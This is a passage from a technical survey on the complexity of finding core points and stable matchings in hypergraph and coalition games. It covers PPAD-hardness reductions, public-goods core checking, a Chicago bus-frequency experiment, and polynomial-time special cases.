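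*Unimodular* hypergraphs have this property. A hypergraph's incidence matrix has a row for each vertex and a column for each hyperedge, with a 1 where the vertex belongs to the hyperedge and a 0 elsewhere. The hypergraph is unimodular if every square matrix formed by deleting rows and columns has determinant 0, 1 or −1. The weights in Scarf's lemma solve a system of linear equations, and solving it involves dividing by one of these determinants. In a unimodular hypergraph, that determinant is 1 or −1, so the weights are whole numbers. For the three players who want to pair up, the matrix for the three pairs has determinant 2, which is why the weights are 1/2.

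In August 2026, Chandrasekaran and Kalathur gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding stable matchings in network hypergraphs, a family of unimodular hypergraphs, and left the general case open. Csáji (2026) has since proved, in *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete*, that the problem is PPAD-complete for unimodular hypergraphs, even if no hyperedge has more than three vertices, no vertex belongs to more than three hyperedges, and no two hyperedges share more than one vertex. A stable matching always exists in a unimodular hypergraph, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one unless PPAD lies in FP.

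Csáji used Claude and ChatGPT to explore proof strategies and test possible constructions, and then simplified the arguments and checked the proofs.

### Students at home and away

The proof starts from Pure-Circuit, which Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues had proved PPAD-complete. The input is a circuit that may contain loops, and the task is to give every node the value 0, 1 or undetermined. Two kinds of gate restrict the values:

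- A *NOR* gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if at least one input is 1. In all other cases its output can have any value.
- A *PURIFY* gate has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or a 1 to both outputs. If the input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

Without PURIFY gates, one could solve every circuit by leaving all the nodes undetermined.

Csáji represents the nodes by vertices that he calls students. A student's first choice is a *home* hyperedge in the part of the hypergraph that computes the node, and their second choice is an *input* hyperedge in the part that reads it. A student who gets their home hyperedge is at home and would not leave it for the input hyperedge. A student who does not get it is away, and is available to the part that reads the node. The parts of the hypergraph affect each other only through these students.

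Each node has a *value student* and an *opposite student*:

| Value student | Opposite student | Value of the node |
|---|---|---|
| away | at home | 1 |
| at home | away | 0 |
| at home | at home | undetermined |
| away | away | undetermined |

Small groups of hyperedges then act as logic gates. The gate for "a or b" uses students a and b, two helpers s and t, and an output student y. Its hyperedges are {a, s}, {b, t} and {s, t, y}, and the last is y's home. Helper s prefers {a, s} and helper t prefers {b, t}. If a is away, a and s take {a, s}, so s is not available for {s, t, y} and y is away too. The same happens if b is away. If a and b are both at home, s, t and y have no option but {s, t, y}, so y is at home. If "away" counts as 1, the value of y is therefore the OR of a and b.

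A NOR gate needs one OR and one AND. Its output should be 1 when both inputs are 0, that is, when both inputs' opposite students are away. The output's value student therefore computes the AND of the inputs' opposite students, and the output's opposite student computes the OR of the inputs' value students. The gate doesn't have to invert any value, because each node already has a student for its opposite.

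### Breaking ties with two marriage markets

PURIFY is harder to build. If both students of its input are at home, nothing in the input favours 0 over 1, but the gate must still produce a definite output. Csáji breaks the tie with two small marriage markets. Each has two men, m and m′, and two women, f and f′:

| Person | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| m | f | f′ |
| m′ | f′ | f |
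| f | m′ | m |
| f′ | m | m′ |

Such a market has two stable matchings. The *men's matching* pairs m with f and m′ with f′, which gives both men their first choice. The *women's matching* pairs m with f′ and m′ with f, which gives both women their first choice.

The construction makes three additions:

- An output student joins m and f′ in their hyperedge, which becomes that student's home. The student is therefore at home in the women's matching and away in the men's.
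- A new hyperedge joins the two men called m, one from each market. Each of them ranks it below f and above f′.
- An input student who is away can pair with f′, who ranks that student below m and above m′.

Suppose first that both input students are at home. If both markets settled on the women's matching, the two men called m would rather be with each other, and their hyperedge would block the result. At least one market therefore settles on the men's matching, and its output student is away.

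If the input student of market 1 is away, the men's matching is no longer stable there, because f′ would leave m′ for the student. Market 1 must then have the women's matching, so market 2 must have the men's. If both input students are away, neither market can keep its men's matching, and the two men called m end up together.

| Input students away | Output students away |
|---|---|
| neither | one or both |
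| only the one in market 1 | only the one in market 2 |
| only the one in market 2 | only the one in market 1 |
| both | both |

By the first row of the table, when both students of the PURIFY gate's input are at home, at least one of the two markets' output students is away. These output students are the opposite student of the gate's output v and the value student of its output w. The other student of each output is at home in this case, so v is 0 or w is 1. A second pair of markets, with every input and output inverted, handles the case in which both input students are away.

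The whole hypergraph must also be unimodular to guarantee that a stable matching exists. Csáji draws a graph with a point for each vertex and each hyperedge, and a line wherever a vertex belongs to a hyperedge. With these limits on size and degree, a theorem by Camion implies that the hypergraph is unimodular if every ring without shortcuts in this graph has a length divisible by four. The three players who want to pair up give a ring of length six. Each part can be checked separately by measuring the paths between the students who connect it to other parts. An inverter on its own would fail this check, but inverters occur only in the second pair of markets, where every such path passes through two of them.

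### Kernels in perfect graphs

The same result settles an older question about kernels. A graph is *perfect* if, in the graph itself and in every graph left after deleting some of its vertices, the fewest colours that give neighbours different colours equals the size of the largest clique. A ring of five vertices is not perfect because it needs three colours but its largest cliques have two vertices.

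In 1996 Boros and Gurvich proved that a perfect graph always has a kernel if its arcs are clique-acyclic, but nobody knew how to find one quickly. Replacing each hyperedge with a vertex turns Csáji's hypergraphs into perfect graphs and their stable matchings into kernels. Finding such a kernel is therefore PPAD-hard, even in perfect graphs with no clique of four vertices. The problem is PPAD-complete if the input also lists the maximal cliques (those not contained in a larger clique).

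### University Dual Admission

Csáji's other main result concerns University Dual Admission, a problem from Hungarian higher education. Students apply to programs, each belonging to a university. Programs and universities both have limited places and their own rankings of the applicants, and a student needs a place at both. An assignment is stable if no student would rather be in another program where the program and its university each either has room for the student or would replace someone it ranks lower.

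A stable assignment of students to programs always exists. Finding one is PPAD-complete even if each program has one place and at most two applicants, each student applies to at most two programs, and each university has at most nine places.

With larger capacities, the proof can break ties by counting. Each node of the circuit now has three students. The node's value is 0 if all three are at home, 1 if all three are away, and undetermined otherwise. A PURIFY gate becomes one university with seven places. The gate's outputs, v and w, each have three students whose homes are at this university, and up to three input students may arrive. The university ranks arriving students highest, then four reserve students, then the students of w, then those of v. Two of the reserves want the homes of two of v's students, and the other two want the homes of two of w's, but the programs themselves prefer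 the students of v and w.

With at most one arrival, there are enough places for everyone at home, and all the students of w stay there. If two students arrive, eight students compete for seven places:

1. The university turns away its lowest-ranked student, who belongs to v. A reserve student takes the empty seat, so the university is still one over the limit.
2. The same happens to v's next student.
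3. When v's last student leaves, no reserve wants the seat, and the number falls to seven.

If the university is one student over its limit, all three students of v therefore have to leave. With three arrivals, it is two over, and the students of w have to leave too. So w has the value 0 when at most one student arrives, and v has the value 1 when two or more arrive, which means that at least one output is always definite.

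If all capacities are one, a linear-time algorithm can find a stable assignment. Nobody knows the smallest capacity between two and nine at which the problem becomes PPAD-complete. The proof also covers a class of job markets for couples, where each student stands for a couple with one partner working at the "university" and the other at the "program".

### When no solution is guaranteed

A hypergraph may have no stable matching in whole numbers, and deciding whether it has one is NP-complete, even if every hyperedge joins three vertices, one from each of three groups. Deciding whether a directed graph has a kernel is also NP-complete. According to Csáji's 2022 paper, so is deciding whether a trade network has a stable flow in whole numbers, even with only two goods.

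A stable matching always exists in a unimodular hypergraph, so by the theorem of Megiddo and Papadimitriou, finding one cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP. But Chandrasekaran and Kalathur point out that finding the best stable matching, according to given weights on the hyperedges, is NP-hard even in laminar hypergraphs, where any two hyperedges are either disjoint or nested. Finding an arbitrary stable matching in a laminar hypergraph takes only polynomial time.

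## What changes when coalitions are described by a formula instead of a list?

Kintali and colleagues proved that finding a core point is hard in games described by a list of every coalition that matters, each with at most four members. In many real disputes, though, any group could act on its own. The 77 community areas of Chicago, for example, can form 2⁷⁷ − 1 coalitions, about 1.5 × 10²³, so a realistic description of such a game has to be compact.

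Bodwin (2017), in *Testing Core Membership in Public Goods Economies*, separates three tasks: finding a core point, checking whether a proposed point is in the core, and deciding whether the core is empty. When the coalitions are listed, checking takes one pass through the list and one linear program, and the problem of finding a core point is in PPAD because of this. When a formula describes the coalitions, there is no list to scan, so checking may require a search through exponentially many coalitions.

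Finding a core point from a compact description is at least as hard as finding one from a list, provided the compact form can express every listed game. A form that can express only some of those games may make core points easier to find but still leave them hard to check.

### Pooled budgets and public goods

Martínez Mori and Toriello (2025) introduced a narrower form of this kind, the public-goods games described at the start, in *Cooperation and the Design of Public Goods* (retitled *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* in the July 2026 revision). A coalition can carry out any plan that its members' pooled resources cover. If player i values each unit of good j at vᵢⱼ, a plan that produces xⱼ units of each good j gives player i a utility of Σⱼ vᵢⱼxⱼ. Because the goods are public, every member enjoys the full amount of each one.

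The game is balanced if no player puts a negative total value on any plan that some coalition could afford. This condition holds if every player puts a nonnegative value on every good. The proof combines the coalitions' plans by their weights in a balanced collection, much as Shapley averaged bundles of traded goods. Because the goods here are public, player i also receives the plans of coalitions that exclude i, but these don't make i worse off if the values are nonnegative.

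In the earlier example with two players and three goods, player 1 values the goods at 1, 0 and 2/3, and player 2 values them at 0, 1 and 2/3. If the players combine the plans they would choose alone, they buy one unit of each player's favourite good, which gives (1, 1). The argument above guarantees only this outcome, and the two players together can block it by spending both units on the third good, which gives (4/3, 4/3).

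No coalition blocks (4/3, 4/3), since the players have only two units of money and each unit produces at most 4/3 of utility in total. The core is a bent line from (3/2, 1) through (4/3, 4/3) to (1, 3/2). Beyond either end, one of the players would do better alone. The midpoint of the two ends, (5/4, 5/4), is not in the core, so the core is not convex and no single linear program describes it.

Negative values can leave the core empty. Suppose three players each bring one unit, and each unit of either of two goods costs one unit. Players 1 and 2 value each unit of the first good at 2/3 and each unit of the second at 1/3, while player 3 values them at −2/3 and 1/3. Players 1 and 2 can get 4/3 each by buying two units of the first good, so at least one of them must get 4/3 or more in any core point. With three units to spend, reaching 4/3 takes at least one unit of the first good, which leaves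 player 3 with at most 0, less than the 1/3 player 3 can get alone.

### A point that is hard to check

Martínez Mori and Toriello proved that deciding whether a given attainable vector is in the core is co-NP-complete for balanced games of this kind. This holds even if money is the only resource, every good costs one unit, every player brings one unit, no value is negative, and the vector gives every player 1.

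The proof is a reduction from three-dimensional matching, an NP-complete problem. Its input is three sets of n elements and a collection of m triples, each with one element from each set. The question is whether n of the triples cover all 3n elements.

The game has a player for each element and a player for each triple. There is one good for each triple and one common good. With n = 2 and m = 3 there are nine players, and a unit of each good is worth the following:

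| | Common good | Goods of the triples |
|---|---|---|
| Player of an element | 1/9 | 1/7 if the triple contains the element, 13/112 if not |
| Player of a triple | 1/9 | 2/7 for the player's own triple, 0 for the others |

If all nine players put their money into the common good, each gets exactly 1. This is the vector to check.

Suppose two of the triples cover all six elements. The two players for these triples and the six element players together have eight units of money, and they spend four on each triple's goods. Each triple player then gets 4 × 2/7 = 8/7. Each element player gets 4 × 1/7 from the triple containing their element and 4 × 13/112 from the other, for a total of 29/28. Everyone in the coalition gets more than 1, so the coalition blocks the vector.

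If no two triples cover all the elements, no coalition can block:

1. Triple players cannot block without element players, because the three of them have too little money. An element player gets at most 1/7 per unit of money and so needs more than seven units. A blocking coalition must therefore have at least eight members, including at least two triple players.
2. All three triple players cannot take part. A unit of money is worth at most 1/3 to the three of them in total, so even nine units would give them an average of only 1. The coalition therefore consists of two triple players and all six element players.
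3. The two triples miss some element. If the coalition spends everything on their two goods, the missed element's player gets 8 × 13/112 = 13/14. Each unit moved to the third triple's good adds at most 3/112, so it would take more than 8/3 units to lift this player above 1. But each unit moved costs the two triple players 2/7 in total, and they have only 2/7 to spare, so the coalition must move less than one unit.

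The vector is therefore in the core exactly when the matching problem has no solution. For larger n the fractions change, but the argument is the same.

Every game in the reduction is balanced, so a core point exists. Yet unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can tell for every vector whether it is in the core. Finding a core point then does not meet PPAD's requirement that solutions be checkable in polynomial time. Martínez Mori and Toriello conclude that officials may be unable to tell whether every group will support a public plan, and that the groups may be unable to tell whether they could do better. Bodwin objects that the core is a less convincing standard of stability if players need exponential time to discover that they could gain by leaving.

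### Core points that come with a proof

The theorem shows that one particular vector is hard to check, but other core points of the same game may be easy to find and certify.

*Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2025) studies the same setting as the hardness theorem, with one shared budget and nonnegative values. A Lindahl equilibrium is an outcome of an imaginary market in which each player faces personal prices for the public goods, and it always lies in the core. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain et al., 2016) shows that in this setting, if the players have equal budgets, the equilibrium is the plan that maximises the product of their utilities. Convex programming can approximate this plan to any accuracy, but the exact plan may involve irrational numbers.

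The maximum comes with a short certificate. If every player brings one unit and every good costs one unit, the utilities u at the maximum satisfy one inequality for each good j:

Σᵢ vᵢⱼ / uᵢ ≤ 1.

Any attainable vector that satisfies these inequalities is in the core. Suppose a coalition S spends its |S| units of money on its own plan, and consider the ratio of each member's utility under this plan to uᵢ. By the inequalities, each unit of money adds at most 1 to the sum of these ratios, so the sum is at most |S|. The average ratio is therefore at most 1, so at least one member does not gain.

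In the two-player example, (4/3, 4/3) gives 3/4, 3/4 and 1 for the three goods, so it passes. The point (3/2, 1) is also in the core, but it gives 10/9 for the third good and fails. In the matching game with nine players, the vector that gives everyone 1 produces 17/16 for every triple's good whether or not two triples cover all the elements, so the test cannot settle the hard cases.

Martínez Mori and Toriello conjecture a stronger theorem about all core points of a game. They suggest adding goods to the reduction so that the vector of ones, if it is in the core at all, is the only core point. They have not carried this out, because the extra goods complicate the counting. The approach looks unlikely to work for games with one budget and nonnegative values, because the vector that maximises the product is always in the core. A unique core point would have to be that vector, and one could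 verify it quickly using the inequalities. A proof would probably need a richer model, such as one with several resources.

In Bodwin's model of public goods, it is fairly easy to check whether any given proposal is in the core. Each player chooses how much effort to contribute, everyone gains when others contribute more, and utilities are concave, so extra effort brings diminishing returns. The algorithm starts with the coalition of all n players. In each round it either finds that the current coalition can block the proposal or removes the player least likely to take part in any block. After at most n rounds it has found a blocking coalition or removed everybody. Most of the computation goes into solving convex programs, and the number of programs is proportional to n.

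The players in Bodwin's games always welcome each other's contributions. In the games of Martínez Mori and Toriello, players disagree about what to buy with shared money, so a coalition may gain from a new member's budget but lose from having to satisfy that member.

### Cutting away blocked plans

A planner usually wants the core point that best serves some goal, such as the highest total utility or the highest utility for the worst-off player. Martínez Mori and Toriello designed a cutting-plane method for this purpose:

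1. Find the best plan that all the players together can afford, ignoring smaller coalitions.
2. Look for a coalition that can give each of its members a gain of more than a small tolerance δ. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, add a linear inequality that excludes the current plan but no core point, and find the best plan that remains. Then return to step 2.

Step 2 solves a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each player has a variable that is 1 if the player joins the coalition and 0 otherwise, and the program maximises the smallest gain among the coalition's members. If the maximum is 0, the plan is in the core. Commercial solvers can often solve such programs, but they are not guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

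The method builds the inequality in step 3 from the current plan, which is a corner of the remaining region. It follows each edge out of this corner to the point where the coalition can no longer block, then cuts through these points. The utilities that a coalition can beat form a convex set, so the coalition also blocks every plan between the corner and the cut.

Suppose the goal in the two-player example is to maximise player 1's utility. The first plan spends everything on player 1's favourite good and gives (2, 0), which player 2 blocks alone. Moving along the edge towards (4/3, 4/3), player 2 stops blocking at (3/2, 1), and the cut requires u₂ ≥ 1. The best remaining point is (3/2, 1), which is in the core. (The actual method works with plans and utilities together, since a list of inequalities for the utilities alone could be enormous.)

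If δ is positive, the method stops after finitely many rounds, but Martínez Mori and Toriello give no useful limit on their number.

### Bus lines in Chicago

They tried the method on the frequencies of 499 bus lines in and around Chicago. The lines are the public goods, and fares pay for them. Running a line more often costs more, in proportion to its length. The value a rider gives a line depends on the longer of the two walks between its stops and the ends of the trip. The value is 1 if that walk is at most 400 metres, and falls steadily to 0 at 1,600 metres.

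The 2025 version has 1,430 players, each representing a ride-hailing trip from 1 July 2024. The 2026 revision covers 70,524 trips and 77 areas. Martínez Mori and Toriello considered two goals, maximizing the minimum utility and maximizing the total utility. For each goal, they ran 100 rounds on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and limited each search for a blocking coalition to five minutes, so the searches for one goal could take at most 500 minutes.

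Neither run reached the core. When the goal was the highest minimum utility, some coalition could still multiply every member's utility by about 1.5 under the final plan. When the goal was the highest total utility, the factor was about 2. The solver finished every search within the limit for the first goal, so 1.5 is close to the true maximum. The search took much longer for the second goal, and larger improvements may exist.

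The results suggest that checking was not the main obstacle for the first goal, even though it is co-NP-complete in general. In the 2025 version, the improvements available to coalitions shrank sharply over the first 20 to 30 rounds and then stalled. New cuts were almost parallel to earlier ones, and the calculations became numerically unstable. Since the model has one budget and no negative values, the plan that maximises the product of utilities would be in the core, and convex programming could approximate it. However, this plan would generally not be the best core point for either goal.

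The cuts changed who gets good service. In the 2025 version, the first plan for maximizing the minimum utility ran some long suburban lines very often. A later plan neglected the lakeshore north of downtown, and the method found a coalition of riders who could block that plan. The next plan ran the lakeshore line more often. By the end, service had shifted towards downtown and other places where many riders want the same lines. Many riders gained, especially those above the median, but the minimum utility fell. Under the other goal, a small minority who had received very good service lost much of it, and total utility fell.

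Martínez Mori and Toriello warn that linear utilities distort the second case. Under them, a tenth bus per hour counts as much as the first, so the plan with the highest total utility spends most of the money on a few lines that a few riders value highly.

### When the core may be empty

Without balancedness, one also has to ask whether a core point exists. For compact TU games, *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) shows that if the core is empty, some collection of at most n coalitions makes demands that no division can satisfy together. Such a collection is a short proof of emptiness, so deciding whether the core is nonempty is in co-NP for a wide range of compact forms. The problem is co-NP-complete for forms that can express graph games, in which a coalition's value is the sum of the weights on the links between its members.

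Without transfers, the question can be harder. It asks whether there is an outcome that every coalition fails to block. Questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes a quick test?" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and co-NP. Even checking a proposed x may be co-NP-complete.

In hedonic games, for example, the players split into groups, and each player cares only about who else is in their own group. In an additive hedonic game, each player assigns a value to every other player and adds up the values within the group. According to *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015), checking whether a given split is in the core of an additive game is co-NP-complete, and Woeginger proved that deciding whether any split is in the core is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones.

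*Fractional Hedonic Games* (2017) proves the same two results for games in which players want a high *average* value in their group, even when any two players value each other at 1 if they are friends and 0 if they are not. A group of k mutual friends gives each member (k − 1)/k, so looking for a blocking coalition can involve looking for a large group of mutual friends, which is NP-hard.

*Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2014) starts from a TU game and adds constraints on how the players may divide the proceeds. In one example, three brothers share a money-box holding €7.90 in coins, and their mother sets minimum ratios between their shares. The constraints raise the complexity of deciding whether the core is nonempty from co-NP to Σ₂ᵖ. Checking a proposed division can also become harder. If the constraints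 need extra integer variables, such as how many of each coin a brother receives, deciding whether a division is even possible can be NP-complete, and one must still show that no coalition blocks it.

The question can also be hard when the coalitions are listed. *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* shows that deciding whether the core is nonempty is NP-complete for concisely described superadditive games, with or without transfers. In a superadditive game, separate groups can achieve together whatever they can achieve apart. This does not guarantee a core point. The game with three players who can only split into pairs and singles is superadditive, but its core is empty.

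## Which cases can be solved in polynomial time?

The games used to prove PPAD-completeness have many players who cannot transfer utility to one another, and their coalitions overlap in complicated ways. Limiting the number of players, allowing transfers, or simplifying the overlaps can each make it possible to find a core point in polynomial time.

### Few players

A core point can be found in polynomial time for any fixed number of players m. By Scarf's lemma, some set of m columns gives a core point, so a computer can try every such set. If the matrices have n columns, there are at most nᵐ sets. Testing each one is quick, since it only requires solving m linear equations to see whether the weights are nonnegative and checking whether any column of C exceeds the row minima.

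| Players | Columns | Sets to try | Time at a million sets per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 75,287,520 | 75 seconds |
| 5 | 200 | 2,535,650,040 | 42 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | about 1.7 × 10¹³ | 200 days |
| 50 | 1,000 | about 9.5 × 10⁸⁴ | 3 × 10⁷¹ years |

For a committee of five, 100 columns are enough to describe a fairly detailed game. Five columns represent the individual members, which leaves almost four utility vectors for each of the 25 coalitions of two, three or four members. The method is useless for 50 players because the number of players is the exponent. Doubling the number of columns multiplies the number of sets by about 34 with five players, but by more than 10¹⁵ with 50.

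When there are few players, we can even find the *best* core point. As we saw with the listed form, raising each player's utility in a core point to a listed number or 0 gives another core point. So if the objective never decreases when a player's utility rises, as with total utility, we only need to test vectors made of these numbers. With five players and 20 possible values each, there are 3.2 million vectors.

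Some problems can be solved quickly even if only one kind of participant is few in number. In University Dual Admission, each student needs a place both in a program and at the university that runs it. *Stable Hypergraph Matching in Unimodular Hypergraphs* (Biró, Csáji and Schlotter, 2025) gives an algorithm for this problem that is fast when there are few universities. For each university, the algorithm guesses either the lowest-ranked admission the university will make or that it will have places left. This leaves a two-sided market between students and programs, which is easy to solve, and the algorithm then checks whether the solution fits the guesses. It tries every combination of guesses, so three universities with 200 possible admissions each give 201³ combinations, about 8 million, while 20 such universities give about 10⁴⁶.

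### Payments between players

If players can pay one another and the input lists the coalitions, finding a core point reduces to linear programming, as in the earlier example with money. In general, the program looks for the cheapest way to satisfy every coalition:

minimise x₁ + … + xₘ, subject to Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S) for every listed coalition S, summed over the members i of S.

The list of coalitions includes each player alone. If the minimum total payoff that satisfies every listed coalition is at most v(N), the players can afford it and can give any leftover money to any of them. If the minimum is higher, the core is empty.

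Suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 4 together, players 2 and 3 can earn 5, players 1 and 3 can earn 3, and a player alone earns nothing. The linear program returns (1, 3, 2), which totals 6. Adding the inequalities for the three pairs and halving the result shows that no division with a smaller total works. These halves are the weights of a balanced collection, and in general the *dual* of the linear program is the problem of finding such weights. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem follows from this duality, and Kintali and colleagues note that the theorem also gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

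The core of such a game is a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that contains every weighted average of two core points, so linear programming can also choose among core points. If the three players can earn 7 together, for instance, it can find a core point that gives the worst-off player as much as possible. That player gets 2, as in (2, 3, 2).

### A game where mixing solutions fails

Without payments, a mixture of two solutions may not be a solution, as in the earlier preference game with player x. The full game, by Kintali and colleagues, has seven players. Six form the pairs (a₁, a₂), (b₁, b₂) and (c₁, c₂), and each likes its partner best and itself second. If a₁ puts weight w on itself, a₂ puts w on a₁ and 1 − w on itself, so any w from 0 to 1 is consistent. The seventh player, x, likes a₁ best, then b₁, then c₁, then itself.

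No mixture strictly between the two equilibria described earlier is an equilibrium. If the first equilibrium has share λ of the mixture, x puts only λ/2 on b₁, although it could put more there, and still puts weight on c₁, which it likes less. This does not make the game hard, because anyone can choose a value for each pair and then work out what x should do.

### Preferences that players return

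The seven-player game also belongs to a class that Kintali and colleagues proved easy. They call a preference game *symmetric* if the players can be put in an order with the following property: whenever a player likes an earlier player better than itself, the earlier player also likes that player better than itself. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which every weight is 0 or 1. One way to find it is to go through the players from last to first:

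1. If the player likes someone who has already kept weight 1 better than itself, it keeps 0. Otherwise it keeps 1.
2. After everyone has had a turn, each player who kept 0 puts weight 1 on its favourite among those who kept 1.

A player who kept 0 cannot improve, because it has already put all its weight on its favourite available player. A player who kept 1 cannot improve either, because it likes no other player who kept 1. By the first step, it likes no later player who kept 1. If it liked an earlier one, that player would like it back and so would have kept 0.

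In the seven-player game, we can put x first. If we then go through the players from last to first, c₂, b₂ and a₂ keep 1, their partners keep 0, and x keeps 1 because the three players it prefers to copy all keep 0. The circle of three players who each prefer to copy the next is not symmetric in any order, because the last player in the order prefers to copy an earlier player who does not prefer to copy it back.

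Kintali and colleagues' algorithm runs from first to last instead, so their proof works only if admiration is mutual. Suppose player 1 admires player 2, but player 2 prefers itself. This game fits their definition, but their algorithm would let player 1 keep 1 and make player 2 copy player 1, which player 2 would refuse. Reversing the order fixes the algorithm without changing the definition.

### Two-sided matching

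The stable marriage problem can be solved in polynomial time because everyone belongs to one of two sides and only pairs across the sides matter. In Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance algorithm, men propose to women in order of preference, and each woman keeps the best proposal she has received so far. No man proposes to the same woman twice, so the algorithm needs at most 10,000 proposals for 100 men and 100 women.

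Scarf's procedure also solves this problem in polynomial time if it breaks ties well. Ties are common because, when k men and k women all have partners, a feasible basis has 2k columns, of which the k columns for the couples have weight 1 and the other k have weight 0. Many pivots just exchange columns of weight 0, and breaking a tie badly could make the procedure cycle.

Faenza and colleagues avoid this with a rule that brings in the men one at a time. They call the man brought in most recently the *separator*. In each round, the column that enters the feasible basis is some man's worst column in the subordinating set. The authors prove that one of two kinds of column can always leave:

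- *A woman's worst column.* The next ordinal pivot raises her utility and lowers a man's, much as in deferred acceptance, where women trade up while men move down their lists.
- *The separator's option of staying single.* The men brought in so far then have a stable matching with the women, and the next man joins.

Each round therefore either increases the women's total utility or brings in another man, and later rounds never undo either kind of progress. Since there are k men and the women's total utility can take at most about k² values, the number of rounds grows at most with the square of the number of people. Faenza and colleagues also proved that the path stays short after a standard small change to the vector b that removes the ties, so a programmer can run the ordinary procedure without the special rule.

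### Coalitions that form paths

The problem can also be solvable in polynomial time for larger coalitions if they have a tree structure. The results below concern integral stable matchings, where each player joins one coalition or stays alone. Such a matching gives a core point of the corresponding game, in which each coalition has one utility vector.

An *arborescence hypergraph* can be pictured as water pipes that branch out from a reservoir and never rejoin. Each pipe has an owner, and a coalition consists of the owners of successive pipes in the direction of flow. If the pipes do not branch, each coalition owns a stretch of a single line, and the hypergraph is a *subpath hypergraph*. As examples of this case, Biró and colleagues suggest towns along a road, or political parties on a left–right scale that form coalitions only with their neighbours.

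Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that, on any arborescence hypergraph, Scarf's procedure needs at most as many rounds as there are players. With 50 players and 1,000 columns, that is at most 50 rounds, compared with about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of 50 columns. The bound again depends on how ties are broken. Each column corresponds to an arrow between two junctions of the pipe network, and the arrows of a feasible basis form a tree. To bring in an arrow from junction v to junction w, the procedure follows the tree's path from v to w and removes the first forward arrow with weight 0, or the first forward arrow if none has weight 0. The owners' numbers increase towards the reservoir, and a separator, defined much as for marriages, moves to a higher number in every round.

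This method does more than adapt an older one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues know of no simpler matching algorithm underlying their rule. A linear program that exactly describes stable marriages can have fractional corners even for a subclass of these hypergraphs.

A *network hypergraph* is more general. It can be pictured as a set of one-way streets that form no loops, even if one ignores their directions. Each street has an owner, and a coalition consists of the owners of the streets on a route. Two-sided matching is the special case in which all streets meet at one junction, with the men's streets leading in and the women's leading out, so every couple is a route of two streets.

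The three players who want to pair up do not fit the one-way street model. If their three streets met at a junction, at least two would both lead in or both lead out, so those two could not form a route. Two-way streets would make all three pairs routes, but, as noted earlier, these players may have no stable matching without fractions.

Chandrasekaran and Kalathur use this difference to find stable matchings in network hypergraphs. Suppose that, in some set of one-way routes, every two share a street. Then all the routes share one street:

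1. Because the streets form a tree, all the routes pass through some common junction, and every two of them share a street at that junction.
2. If some route uses only one street there, all the others must use that street too.
3. Otherwise, take a route P that enters by street a and leaves by street b. Suppose a route Q avoids a and a route R avoids b. To share a street with P, route Q must leave by b and route R must enter by a. Then Q and R share no street at the junction, which is impossible. So either all the routes use a, or all of them use b.

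The owner of the shared street ranks all these routes, so the owner prefers one of them to all the others. The graph that represents these preferences is therefore clique-acyclic, and its kernels are the stable matchings. Pass-Lanneau, Igarashi and Meunier had already found a polynomial-time algorithm for finding kernels in graphs of this type. Chandrasekaran and Kalathur found the connection in a conversation with ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Max and then verified it. It is still not known whether Scarf's procedure is also fast on network hypergraphs.

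### Clusters and nested groups

Now let the players be towns joined by roads that form no loops, and let a coalition be any connected cluster of towns on a given list. This is a *subtree hypergraph*. A cluster may branch, whereas a route may not. Biró and colleagues solve this case with a short algorithm. Choose any town as the capital, and call the town in each cluster that is nearest the capital its *gateway*. Then:

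1. Pick the cluster whose gateway is farthest from the capital. Set it aside, and delete every cluster that its gateway likes less.
2. Repeat with the remaining clusters until none are left.
3. Go back through the clusters that were set aside, from last to first, and form each one whose gateway is still free.

Take four towns in a row, A, B, C and D, with A as the capital:

| Town | Clusters from most to least preferred |
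|---|---|
| A | {A,B} |
| B | {A,B}, {B,C}, {B,C,D} |
| C | {B,C}, {C,D}, {B,C,D} |
| D | {B,C,D}, {C,D} |

The algorithm sets aside {C,D}, whose gateway is C, and deletes {B,C,D}, which C likes less. It then sets aside {B,C} and finally {A,B}. Going back through these in reverse order, it forms {A,B}, skips {B,C} because B is taken, and forms {C,D}. Town C would rather be with B, but B is already in its first choice, {A,B}.

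The method works because of the order in which the algorithm picks clusters. When it picks a cluster, every remaining cluster that overlaps the picked one also contains the picked one's gateway. The algorithm then goes back through the clusters in reverse order. If a cluster's gateway is still free, so are all its other towns. If the gateway is taken, it is in a cluster it prefers, so the skipped cluster cannot block.

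In a *laminar hypergraph*, any two coalitions are disjoint or nested, like the teams, departments and divisions of a firm. For this case, Biró and colleagues give an algorithm that also works when people take part in several projects at once. It considers projects in order of group size, smallest first, and adds a project if every member wants it, either because they have time or because they prefer it to one of their current projects. Everyone who now has too many projects names their worst one, and the algorithm drops each named project that is not contained in another named one. A dropped project always lies inside the new one, so all its members get the new project in exchange. The least-favourite project of a fully occupied person therefore never gets worse, and a project they have rejected cannot become attractive again.

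The algorithm finds some stable set of projects, but deciding whether a particular project belongs to any stable set is NP-complete, even if each person can join only one project. In an ordinary two-sided market, by contrast, one can find a stable matching of maximum total weight in polynomial time.

### Where hardness begins

Every laminar hypergraph is a subpath hypergraph, every subpath hypergraph is an arborescence hypergraph, and every arborescence hypergraph is both a network hypergraph and a subtree hypergraph. Neither of the last two classes contains the other. The difficulty of finding a stable matching also depends on whether a player may join several coalitions at once:

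| Coalitions | One per player | Several per player |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a two-sided market | polynomial | polynomial |
| Laminar | polynomial | polynomial |
| Subpath | polynomial | open |
| Arborescence | polynomial | no polynomial-time method known |
| Network | polynomial | PPAD-complete |
| Subtree | polynomial | NP-hard to decide whether a solution exists |
| Unimodular | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

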